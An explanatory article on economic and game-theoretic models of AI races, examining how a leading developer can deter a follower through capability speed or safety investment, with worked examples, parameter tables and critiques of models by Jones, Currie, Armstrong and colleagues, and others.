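# Deterrence in AI races: how a leader can discourage a follower through safety investment or capabilities investment

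## Leaders, followers and what deterrence means in an AI race

In an AI race, developers, which may be companies or states, compete to be the first to build AI systems powerful enough to give their owner a large and lasting advantage. The developer with the most capable systems is the leader, and any developer behind it is a follower. The leader deters a follower when its choices make the follower prefer accepting defeat to trying to overtake. Spending on capabilities can do this by making overtaking more expensive or more dangerous, and spending on safety can do it by making the leader's victory more acceptable to the follower.

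### The follower's decision

A follower that keeps racing and wins collects the winner's gains, but it has paid for the catching up and has probably cut corners on safety to manage it. A follower that gives up saves that money, gets whatever the winner leaves to the loser, and has to hope that the leader's AI is safe. It races if

S(follower wins) × value of winning − cost of racing > S(leader wins) × value of losing

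where S, the survival probability, is the chance that the winner's AI causes no catastrophe. A catastrophe counts as zero on this scale.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 10 to the follower and losing is worth 8 if the winner's AI is safe, and that both are worth nothing if it is unsafe, ignoring money. The leader's AI would be safe with a probability of 85%, but the follower would have to hurry, so its AI would be safe with a probability of only 75%. Racing then has an expected value of 7.5 for the follower, compared with 6.8 for losing, so the follower races.

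The leader can deter the follower by lowering the value of racing or by raising the value of losing. If the leader speeds up until the follower could pass it only by taking risks that cut the chance of survival to 65%, racing is worth 6.5 and the follower gives up. If the leader instead makes its own AI 95% likely to be safe, losing is worth 7.6, and the follower gives up even though the leader has gone no faster. The follower gives up either way, but the chance of catastrophe is 15% in the first case and 5% in the second.

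A leader that speeds up usually becomes less safe, which lowers the follower's payoff from losing as well as from racing. If the leader's survival probability falls from 85% to 80% as it accelerates, losing is worth 6.4 to the follower, less than the 6.5 from racing, so the follower races again. Speed therefore deters only when it lowers the payoff from racing more than the payoff from losing. Safety spending avoids this problem, but it takes money and time, and a leader that moves slowly is easy to overtake.

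Neither method involves a threat to damage anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes a different kind of deterrence, in which states disable rival AI projects that threaten them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do this, ranging from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. Threats of sabotage also tend to come from states that fear falling behind and to be aimed at the state that is pulling ahead, whereas here the leader deters the follower.

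### The choice without a rival

A leader with no follower would still have to decide how fast to go. That choice is the baseline, because deterrence makes the leader worse off only where it forces a different choice. The economist Charles Jones studied the problem for a whole society in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), where a planner decides how long to run a technology that makes everyone richer and may kill everyone. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), an unreviewed draft of a bachelor's thesis, adds a second team to Jones's problem.

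In Currie's notation the planner picks a pace, *a*. Jones reads this number as the years for which society uses the AI. Currie reads it more loosely, as anything that speeds up AI at the price of more risk, such as faster adoption, deregulation or direct investment in capabilities. Three formulas then describe the world:

- Consumption per person is c = e^(ga), with today's level set to 1. The constant g is the growth that each unit of pace adds.
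- The survival probability is S = e^(−σa). The constant σ is the danger that each unit of pace adds.
- The utility of a survivor is u = ū + ln c. The constant ū is the worth of being alive at today's consumption, when being dead counts as zero.

The logarithm means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, whether it takes a person from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000.

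Since ln c equals ga, the planner maximises expected utility, (ū + ga) × e^(−σa). One more unit of pace adds g to the utility of those who survive. It also puts a further fraction σ of everything they have at risk, and what they have is ū + ga. The planner goes on as long as g is larger than σ(ū + ga) and stops when the two are equal, which happens at

a* = 1/σ − ū/g.

The derivative of expected utility, e^(−σa) × [g − σ(ū + ga)], is positive below a* and negative above it, so a* is the single best pace. If the formula for a* gives a negative number, the planner leaves the AI switched off.

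Putting numbers in requires knowing how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Jones measures this by the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. For the United States, he starts from a value of a statistical life of around $10 million, which is the amount people give up to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one whole life. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, this is about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, v(c) = ū + ln c. Today's consumption is set to 1, so ln c is zero and ū = 6.

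The planner's rule simplifies to using AI until v(c) rises to g/σ. v(c) rises as people grow richer because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar.

Take g = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, so that each unit of pace adds 10% to growth and 1% to the risk of extinction. Then a* = 100 − 60 = 40. Consumption rises by a factor of e^4, about 55, and the survival probability is e^(−0.4), or 67%. At the start, one more unit of pace is worth 0.1 in added utility and costs 1% of 6, or 0.06, so it pays to go on. At a pace of 40 the survivors' utility has risen to 10, and the next unit costs 1% of 10, exactly what it brings in. Expected utility at that point is 6.7, against 6 with no AI at all. (Currie's draft misprints two figures here, giving the ratio of six as 240,000 to 60,000 and the survival probability as 0.67%, but the calculations use the right values.)

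It seems suspicious that a planner would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a gain of 0.7 on a scale that starts at 6, and the result is fragile. Jones calls his values for the yearly risk "completely made up", and he varies both the risk and the shape of utility. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility is logarithmic when γ = 1, and for any higher γ it has an upper limit, however large consumption grows.

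| Danger per unit of pace (σ) | γ | Best pace (a*) | Consumption (today = 1) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the danger lowers the best pace from 40 to zero, because g/σ falls to 5 and a year of life is already worth six years of consumption. The acceptable risk also depends on what AI delivers. In a second model, where the planner faces a single gamble and γ is 2, Jones finds that fast growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

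In the first model, the planner can lower the risk only by slowing down, although Jones notes that investment in safety might also reduce it and that waiting for such a reduction could be the best course. A leader in this model cannot choose between speed and safety as ways to deter a follower, so Currie goes on to a model with two budgets.

The other feature is that the planner counts everyone's gains and losses. Currie gives the winner of the race the planner's payoff, so a leader without a rival would choose a*, the social optimum. This assumption is generous to real companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about social losses. A company that considers only its own profits might choose a pace quite different from a*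 even without a rival, in which case some of the danger in a race would remain even if deterrence worked perfectly.

### Gap, enmity and shared catastrophe

When there are two developers, the capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader starts. Currie measures it in the same units as pace. Each team's total is its starting capability plus the pace it chooses, the larger total wins, and ties go to the leader. If the leader's pace is 40, a follower that starts 2 units behind needs a pace just above 42 to win. With σ = 0.01, this would lower the survival probability from 67.0% to 65.7%. A follower that starts 20 units behind would need a pace above 60, and survival would fall to 55%. A wide gap therefore helps deter the follower by making overtaking dangerous, even before the leader invests in deterrence.

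Nobody has a way to measure Δ. Currie concedes that it has no clear real-world meaning in the simple model, and tries a range of values instead of estimating one.

Enmity, *b*, is the share of the winner's gains that the loser does not get. At zero, the loser gains as much as the winner, so there is nothing to race for. The term comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model Currie used for the rules of the race. That paper defines enmity in terms of utility, so a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster. It mentions teams that would prefer the disaster but does not pursue that case. Currie defines enmity in terms of consumption, so the loser consumes a fraction 1 − *b* of what the winner does.

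The same enmity value therefore means different things in the two models. In the older model, an enmity of 0.3 reduces a losing team's utility by 30%. In Currie's, it reduces the loser's consumption by 30%, which lowers utility by −ln(0.7), or about 0.36 units. That is under 4% of the 10 units a survivor enjoys at the planner's optimum. Enmity in Currie's model has to be close to 1 before losing the race removes a large share of that utility. The loss is 2.3 units at an enmity of 0.9 and 4.6 units at 0.99.

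Any value chosen for a contest between the United States and China, or between two companies, is a guess. Currie uses 0.2 to 0.3 and cites Japan, whose income per person had reached about 77% of the American level by 1980, as a sign that victors do not always keep the gains for themselves. One defeated country that later became the victor's ally is weak evidence for any number, but the example does illustrate that the parameter reflects how the follower expects the winner to treat it. A leader can therefore raise the value of losing by credibly promising to share its gains, just as it can by spending on safety.

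Shared catastrophe is the assumption that a disaster harms every developer, whoever caused it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it permanently ends both firms' profits. The safety method would hardly work without this assumption. If an accident hurt only the developer that caused it, a more careful leader would give the follower no reason to stand down, and the follower might even hope for the leader to have one.

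In Gan's model, the danger a laboratory creates by going faster falls on everyone. Each laboratory bears only its own share of that danger, so it takes too little care and goes faster than the laboratories would collectively want.

The models differ on whose conduct creates the danger. Armstrong and colleagues, like Currie, assume that only the winner's choices affect the risk, so a follower that gives up removes all the risk it would have brought. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a fixed rate, so a trailing firm adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any laboratory, including one that is losing. If Gan is right on this point, a deterred follower that continues risky research still endangers everyone, and a leader gains less safety from deterring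 it than Currie's model implies.

### What kind of evidence exists

Fudenberg and Koh trace the idea of a discouraged follower to 1980s economic models of research races, in which firms watch each other's progress and a firm that falls behind may give up. Research in those models posed no shared danger, so a leader could discourage a follower only by making the prize look out of reach.

Most of what we can say about deterrence in AI comes from small formal models that include the danger. Besides the models above, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Such models are useful for checking whether an argument is consistent and which assumption it depends on. Their numbers deserve much less trust, because Gan presents his as a scenario rather than as estimates, Jones invented his risk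 rates, and the enmity in Currie's model is based on a historical analogy.

The few experiments test something a little different. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a game in which each repeatedly chose between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one. A player's unsafe choices could set back only that player, and nobody could leave the race. The closest a player who was behind could come to accepting defeat was to keep choosing the safe step. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on language models in the same kind of game and cautions that it does not fully represent a real AI company.

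Fernández Domingos and Han describe the direct evidence on AI races in general as limited. There is even less evidence on deterrence, with no measured case of an AI developer dropping out because a leader had spent more on capabilities or safety.

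## How fast the leader must go when speed costs safety

In the simplest models of an AI race, each developer makes a single choice that trades speed against safety. The leader cannot reassure the follower by investing in safety separately, so it can deter the follower only by going fast enough. The models give the minimum speed this requires.

### The highest safety level that still deters

Armstrong and colleagues give each developer a fixed capability and let it pick a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

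Suppose there are two developers, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks a safety level of s, the follower can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays out if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level that deters is therefore Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. The paper gives the same formula, with the brief justification that winning would not make up for the extra risk.

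If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep the follower out only with a safety level of 0.4 or lower, so a disaster is more likely than not even though the follower stays out. When the leader chooses 0.4, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.2, but losing is worth just as much to it (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If the leader raises its safety level to 0.6, the follower can win with a safety level of 0.4. That beats the 0.3 it would get from losing, so it overtakes the leader, and the winning AI is no safer than before.

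Armstrong and colleagues also average over possible gaps by drawing each developer's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 1, the largest possible head start is worth as much as abandoning all safety. For two developers, their formula then gives an average disaster risk of 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at an enmity of 0.5. With five developers and an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 83%, because only the gap between the top two matters to the leader and the runner-up tends to be closer in a larger field.

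Enmity is the easier of the two numbers to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the same model, in which the winner donates a share τ of its profits to good causes. This leaves the developers less to compete for and lowers the effective enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how little the developers care for those causes, on the same scale as e. In the example above, with d at 0.2, a pledge of half the profits cuts the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.28 and lets the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. A pledge of about 65% would allow full safety.

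### A race that also produces growth

In Armstrong's model, the only benefit of going faster is a better chance of winning. Currie keeps most of the rules but assumes that going faster also produces growth, so even a leader without a rival would accept some risk. With the parameters used earlier (g = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and ū = 6), the social optimum a* is a pace of 40, and the leader is worse off only if it has to go faster than that.

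Capability and pace add up as described earlier, with ties going to the leader. If the winner's pace is a, the payoffs are

- (ū + ga) × e^(−σa) for the winner, and
- (ū + ga + ln(1 − b)) × e^(−σa) for the loser.

The negative term ln(1 − b) is the reduction in the loser's utility due to enmity. The loser's own pace does not appear because only the winner's AI matters.

The leader's best reply to a follower's pace of a₂ is the larger of a* and a₂ − Δ. If a* is enough to win, the leader gets the highest payoff possible in the model. Otherwise, the leader goes at a₂ − Δ, which produces a tie, and the leader wins ties. That pace is closer to the social optimum than the follower's, and the leader also keeps the winner's share, so it never prefers to lose once the follower's pace is fixed.

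The follower, facing a leader at pace a, has to go slightly faster than a + Δ to win. Its chance of survival is then lower by a factor of e^(−σΔ). Overtaking is worth (ū + ga) × e^(−σ(a+Δ)), while losing is worth (ū + ga + ln(1 − b)) × e^(−σa). Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by e^(−σa) gives

(ū + ga) × (1 − e^(−σΔ)) = −ln(1 − b).

On the left is the utility that overtaking puts at risk, and on the right is what winning adds. The left side rises with the leader's pace, because survivors have more to lose, while the right side stays the same. A fast enough leader therefore always deters. Solving for a gives the indifference point:

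a_NE = −ln(1 − b) / (g(1 − e^(−σΔ))) − ū/g.

NE stands for Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither developer gains by changing its own alone. A follower overtakes any leader that is slower than a_NE and accepts defeat against any leader at that pace or above. (In Currie's draft the inequalities in the follower's best response are the wrong way round, so that the follower would race only against leaders fast enough to deter it. The proofs have the direction right.)

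The leader plays the larger of a* and a_NE. If a* is larger, deterrence costs it nothing, because the pace it would have chosen without a rival already keeps the follower out. This happens when

g/σ ≥ −ln(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−σΔ)).

### What a narrow lead costs

Currie's main example has an enmity of 0.3 and a gap of 1.8. Winning adds −ln(0.7), or 0.357, to the follower's utility, while overtaking puts 1 − e^(−0.018), or 1.78%, of that utility at risk. The follower gives up once 1.78% of its utility exceeds 0.357, which happens at a utility of about 20. Utility starts at 6 and each unit of pace adds 0.1, so the leader needs a pace of about 140.

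That is three and a half times the social optimum. Survival falls from 67% to 25%, and expected utility falls from 6.7 to 4.9, which is less than the 6 that people would have without AI. (The draft misprints the 25% as 0.25%, and its figure for the social optimum has the same error.) The survivors consume more than a million times as much as people do today, so the example is not suitable as a forecast.

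The result depends heavily on the gap. With everything else the same, the formula gives:

| Capability gap (Δ) | Leader's pace | Survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 298 | 5% | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 140 | 25% | 4.9 |
| 2.5 | 84 | 43% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 61 | 55% | 6.6 |
| 3.63 or more | 40 | 67% | 6.7 |

A gap of about 3.6 restores the social optimum, and a larger gap changes nothing. Below a gap of about 2.3, both developers would be better off if AI did not exist.

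The leader also gets very little for its effort. At a gap of 1.8, its expected utility is 4.93 and the follower's is 4.85. The race has reduced each one's expected utility by far more than that difference.

The damage from the race depends heavily on the form of utility. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2 instead of 1, Currie's formula for that case gives a pace of about 13, compared with a social optimum of 4.5. Survival is 88%, compared with 96% at the optimum. That drop is much smaller than the one from 67% to 25% when γ is 1. The race still leaves people slightly worse off than they would be without AI, at 5.9 compared with 6. The gap that restores the optimum changes little, rising from 3.6 to 4.4.

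A more important assumption, which Currie uses in the proofs without stating, is that a follower that overtakes gets no growth from its extra speed. The follower goes Δ faster than the leader, and a faster pace is supposed to bring growth, but the derivation gives the follower only the consumption that the leader's pace would have produced. The extra Δ therefore adds only risk. The payoff rule as printed would give the follower the growth too. One can defend leaving it out, since a follower that has just caught up has the same total capability as the leader and might be no richer for having taken more risk to get there.

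If the follower does get the extra growth, the leader's pace in the example rises from 140 to about 239, and the gap that restores the social optimum rises from 3.6 to about 29. At the social optimum, a*, the benefit of the growth from another unit of pace equals the harm from the added risk. A follower could therefore go a little faster than a leader at a* with almost no net loss, and it would also win the race. It would be deterred only if it had to go far past a*. So the encouraging conclusion that a modest lead is enough for safe development depends on the assumption that the follower doesn't get the extra growth, which could easily be wrong.

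### Enmity, growth and danger

The leader must go faster when enmity is higher, because the follower has more to gain by winning. At a gap of 1.8, the leader needs a pace of 65 if enmity is 0.2 and 329 if it is 0.5, and in the second case the chance of survival is only 4%. The gap that restores the social optimum also grows with enmity, from 2.3 at an enmity of 0.2 to 7.2 at 0.5 and 26 at 0.9. If enmity is so close to 1 that −ln(1 − b) exceeds g/σ, no gap is large enough.

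A simple rule approximates these figures when b and σΔ are small: the leader can keep to the social optimum if gΔ is at least b. Currie notes this rule without explaining the intuition, but it follows from the planner's choice. At the social optimum, one more unit of pace adds exactly g in risk, because the planner stops speeding up at that point. Overtaking takes Δ extra units and so adds about gΔ in risk, while winning is worth about b. With b = 0.3 and g = 0.1, the approximation gives a minimum gap of 3, slightly below the exact answer.

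In both Armstrong's model and Currie's, the leader slows as the gap widens, until it reaches the social optimum or full safety. Other models partly agree. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a study of states competing over risky technologies, a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A desperate follower far behind might gamble on the kind of shortcut that a one-shot model with a certain winner rules out. A large lead over a very hostile follower is therefore less reassuring than the table above suggests.

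Faster growth slows the leader down, even though it makes AI more valuable. The loser shares in the growth, so the follower becomes rich enough to prefer safety at a lower pace. In the example, the leader has to bring survivors' utility to about 20 whatever the growth rate. If each unit of pace adds 20% to growth instead of 10%, the leader reaches that level at a pace of 70 instead of 140. The new social optimum also happens to be 70, so the race does no harm.

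Currie doubts that this would work on a real rival and finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by arguing that there will be plenty of GDP for everyone. The doubt seems right, because the result holds enmity constant as a share of consumption, and a state that fears domination would not see its share of a larger economy as compensation.

The effect of σ, the danger that each unit of pace adds, is stranger. For an enmity of 0.3 and a gap of 1.8, the formulas give:

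| Danger per unit of pace (σ) | Leader's pace | Survival | Expected utility in the race | Expected utility at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 338 | 18% | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 140 | 25% | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 2% | 41 | 44% | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 8 | 79% | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 3.5% | 0 | 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Everyone becomes worse off as the danger of each unit of pace rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%, but better off as it rises further. Overtaking always takes Δ extra units of pace, so a follower is easier to deter when each unit is more dangerous. Above about 1.7%, the leader can therefore slow down enough to more than offset the added danger. At 3.5%, the follower would not overtake even a leader that had switched its AI off, and neither developer uses the technology.

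A more dangerous technology can help only by weakening a race that was already doing harm, so a planner, who has no follower to discourage, never gains from one. A technology with a danger of 0.5% is still better for everyone than one with a danger of 3.5%. The gain also requires both developers to know how dangerous the technology is, which Currie takes as a reason to make people more aware of AI risk. With logarithmic utility, survival rises all the way down the table, and only expected utility in the race falls and then recovers. The draft instead describes survival as U-shaped, lowest at intermediate levels of danger.

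The last parameter is ū, the value of being alive. Raising it from 6 to 8 lowers both the leader's pace and the social optimum by 20. A society that values life more would therefore run a slower race, but it would need the same lead to run it efficiently.

### A follower that stands ready to overtake

So far the follower has simply accepted defeat. The equilibrium requires something odder, because in both models the developers choose at the same time.

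If the follower in Currie's example gives up and picks a pace of zero, the leader's best reply falls from 140 to 40, because it no longer has anyone to beat. But if the leader goes at 40, the follower would want to go at just over 41.8 and win. The leader stays at 140 only if the follower goes at about 142, which puts the two exactly level, and loses on the tie-break. The follower is willing to do this because, in the model, a loser's pace does it no harm. A real follower would have to pay for a programme that was always on the point of winning, and most people would not say that a company running one had been deterred.

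Armstrong's model works the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the follower's safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e when luck plays no part in the race. With a gap of Δ = 0.2 and an enmity of e = 0.5, the follower's safety level is 0.2. This is Δ below the leader's 0.4, so the two have the same score.

There is also more than one such standoff. If the leader goes at 200 and the follower at 201.8, the leader can't slow down without losing, and the follower doesn't want to speed up and win. Any pace above both a* and a_NE can be an equilibrium in this way, although Currie calls the equilibrium "clearly unique". The formula gives the slowest pace at which the leader deters a follower that wants to overtake. A leader that moved first and was set on winning would choose that pace, but if both choose at once, they could get stuck at a faster one.

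It is not clear that the leader should insist on winning. If the leader in the example stood aside, the follower would win at a pace of 40. The leader would then get the loser's payoff at the social optimum, about 6.5, compared with 4.9 from winning at a pace of 140. It would prefer to stand aside at any gap below about 2.8. In Armstrong's example, a leader that stuck to full safety would lose to a follower with a safety level just below 0.8. It would get 0.4, the same as it gets by deterring the follower, but the chance of disaster would be 20% instead of 60%.

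The leader can't rely on this when the two choose simultaneously. If the follower chooses a speed of 40, the leader's best reply is to match it and win. The follower can foresee this, so it won't choose 40. Both developers would gain if the leader could commit to losing.

### Races that luck can decide

The knife-edge arises because the higher score wins for certain, so a tiny bit of extra caution can turn victory into defeat. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise Armstrong's model to races that depend partly on luck. If the developers' scores are k₁ and k₂, the leader wins with a probability of

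e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each developer wins half the time regardless of score. At m = 10, a developer whose score is higher by 0.1 wins 73% of the time, and as m grows without limit, the developer with the higher score always wins.

They prove that for every positive value of m there is exactly one equilibrium in which each developer picks a definite safety level. As luck disappears, the leader's safety in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e. This is a good reason to take Δ/e seriously even though the race without luck has other equilibria. With some luck, the follower might win by accident, so it has a reason to care how safe its own AI is and will not end up in an arbitrarily reckless standoff. The proof covers Armstrong's payoffs but doesn't establish whether the same argument picks out a_NE in Currie's model.

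Luck also makes the race safer. With the same gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, solving the model's equations for m = 10 gives a safety level of 0.53 for the leader and 0.41 for the follower, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 without luck. The leader can be more careful because a little extra caution now takes away only some of its chance of winning. The leader wins 69% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is 51% instead of 60%. But the follower still has a 31% chance of winning and has not given up, so deterrence in a race like this is a matter of how much safety the follower is willing to sacrifice.

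Emery-Xu and colleagues use the development of the atomic bomb as an illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The American government put far more money into the project, and it later went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the hurry even if a lead was no more decisive than before.

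They also drop the assumption that only the winner's choices affect the risk. If each developer tests its technology along the way, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as in Gan's model. In their simulations of races where capabilities are public, the risk of disaster rises as the loser's share of that risk grows. A developer then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, and the likely loser, which tends to take less care, contributes more of the risk.

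A leader might also be unable to fine-tune its safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models two states that can each only pause or race. Pausing makes a state's AI completely safe if it still wins, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Here too, the winner depends partly on luck, so a state that races against one that pauses improves its odds but can still lose.

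Suppose the rivals are bitter enemies, luck matters little, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. If both race, a gap of 0.3 in the model's units gives the leader a 95% chance of winning. Pausing while the follower races lowers the leader's chance by 13 percentage points, to 82%, but removes the 15% risk of catastrophe that its own victory would carry, so it pauses. The follower still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. It would stop only if a catastrophe were almost four times as bad as a safe win is good.

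Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Racing would not deter the follower either. A racing leader would probably win and bring its own risk whatever the follower did, so pausing would make the follower hardly any safer. The follower would pause only if a catastrophe were about 18 times as bad as a safe win is good. The chance of catastrophe would be 15% if both raced, but it is under 3% when the leader pauses, because the follower's recklessness can do harm only if it wins.

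## Why the follower gives up

In Currie's model, a fast enough leader always deters the follower. This could be because overtaking a fast leader adds more risk than overtaking a slow one, or because it brings the follower less benefit. The second explanation holds only if the follower cares less about money as it grows richer, which may be true of a country but is less plausible for a company.

### Rising risk or a shrinking gain

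Currie illustrates the two explanations with made-up payoffs, which subtract risk from utility:

| Explanation | Leader's pace | Follower races | Follower loses | Extra utility from racing | Extra risk from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising risk | Low | 9 − 3 = 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Rising risk | High | 12 − 10 = 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Shrinking gain | Low | 9 − 3 = 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 3 | 2 |
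| Shrinking gain | High | 10 − 7 = 3 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 1 | 2 |

Under both explanations, the follower races against a slow leader and gives up against a fast one. In the rising-risk explanation, winning always adds 3 to the follower's utility, but the extra risk grows from 2 to 5 as the leader gets faster. In the shrinking-gain explanation, the extra risk stays at 2, but the gain from winning falls from 3 to 1.

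Currie finds it more intuitive that the follower gives up because risk rises, but says that in the model it gives up because the gain shrinks. The survival probability is e^(−σa), so each unit of pace removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of survival. With a gap of 1.8 and σ = 0.01, overtaking removes 1.78% of the follower's remaining chance of survival, however fast the leader is going. In percentage points, the extra risk falls from 1.78 at a pace of 0 to 0.44 at a pace of 140, because by then the chance of survival is only 25%.

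The shrinking gain is harder to find in the formulas. The follower is indifferent between racing and losing when

(ū + ga)(1 − e^(−σΔ)) = −ln(1 − b).

As the leader speeds up, only the cost of the extra risk, on the left, changes. With an enmity of 0.3 and a gap of 1.8, the figures are:

| Leader's pace | Survivor's utility | Gain from winning | Cost of the extra risk | Gain as a share of utility |
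|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 5.9% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.357 | 0.178 | 3.6% |
| 140 | 20 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 26 | 0.357 | 0.464 | 1.4% |

(These amounts apply when an AI at the leader's pace would be safe. If it would not be, the follower loses everything whoever wins.)

With log utility, the payoffs look more like Currie's rising-risk example, with a constant gain and a growing cost. The cost grows because survivors have more to lose, even though overtaking is no more dangerous than before. Dividing the equation by ū + ga expresses the gain relative to what the follower puts at risk, so the gain shrinks and the cost stays constant. The leader's pace is the same either way.

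The gain from winning shrinks in absolute terms if γ is above 1, because extra consumption then loses its value faster. With γ = 2, winning adds 0.43 to utility at a pace of 0 but only 0.12 at a pace of about 13, where the follower gives up, while survivors' utility rises only from 6 to 6.7. The shrinking-gain example fits this version of the model well.

Currie also gives the example that it makes sense to accept an extra 3% risk of extinction to double your consumption from $1,000 to $2,000 a year, but not if you already consume $100,000. The second half of this does not hold under log utility. With Jones's figures for the value of life, someone who consumes $1,000 a year would accept a risk of up to 23% to double it, and someone who consumes $100,000 would still accept up to 9%. With γ = 2, the limit at $100,000 is just under 3%. Under log utility, people become more cautious as they get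 richer, but very slowly, which is why the leader in the main example has to make survivors a million times richer before the follower gives up.

### Wealth and caution

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the same effect of wealth on caution in a planner with no rival. The planner's technology, A, improves at a constant rate and determines the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The risk in each period is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0.

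If x never changed, the risk would keep rising and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. But richer planners choose a lower x, because giving up consumption reduces their utility less and the future they are protecting is more valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call safety "a luxury." If the utility function is curved enough, the risk rises at first and then falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely.

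Both of the planner's reasons appear in Currie's race. With log utility, the follower gives up only because the future becomes more valuable, whereas with γ = 2 it gives up mostly because extra consumption is worth less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that a planner who expects faster growth becomes more careful before the growth arrives. The argument about races depends on this too, since the follower must decide whether to race before AI has made anyone rich.

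There is some evidence that societies behave like this planner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes such models as apparently consistent with data and interprets the sharp rise in spending on alternative energy research as a possible "pivot to safety". But alternative energy can also be profitable, and a country that invests in it does not have to let a rival win. The example is therefore weak evidence that a rich country would accept defeat in a race.

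*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could also prevent the planner's result. A planner that gets richer can use its wealth to make the world safer. Currie's follower becomes cautious without coordination, but the leader has to take more risk to bring that about. If its lead is narrow, the leader has to speed up until the follower expects to be rich enough to stop.

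The effect also requires the catastrophe to be total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in models where a catastrophe only reduces consumption by some percentage, getting richer does not make people willing to give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid it. If the disaster in Currie's race were like this, the loss from it would be a fixed amount of log utility, just like the gain from winning. The extra risk from overtaking, measured in percentage points, falls as the leader speeds up, so a faster leader would make the follower more willing to race.

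### When each step is more dangerous than the last

Currie expects rising risk to matter more in a real AI race, and suggests modelling it with the survival function e^(−σa²), where a is speed. A follower that goes Δ faster than the leader then multiplies its chance of survival by e^(−σ(2aΔ + Δ²)), where a is now the leader's speed, so overtaking by a given margin is more dangerous when the leader is faster.

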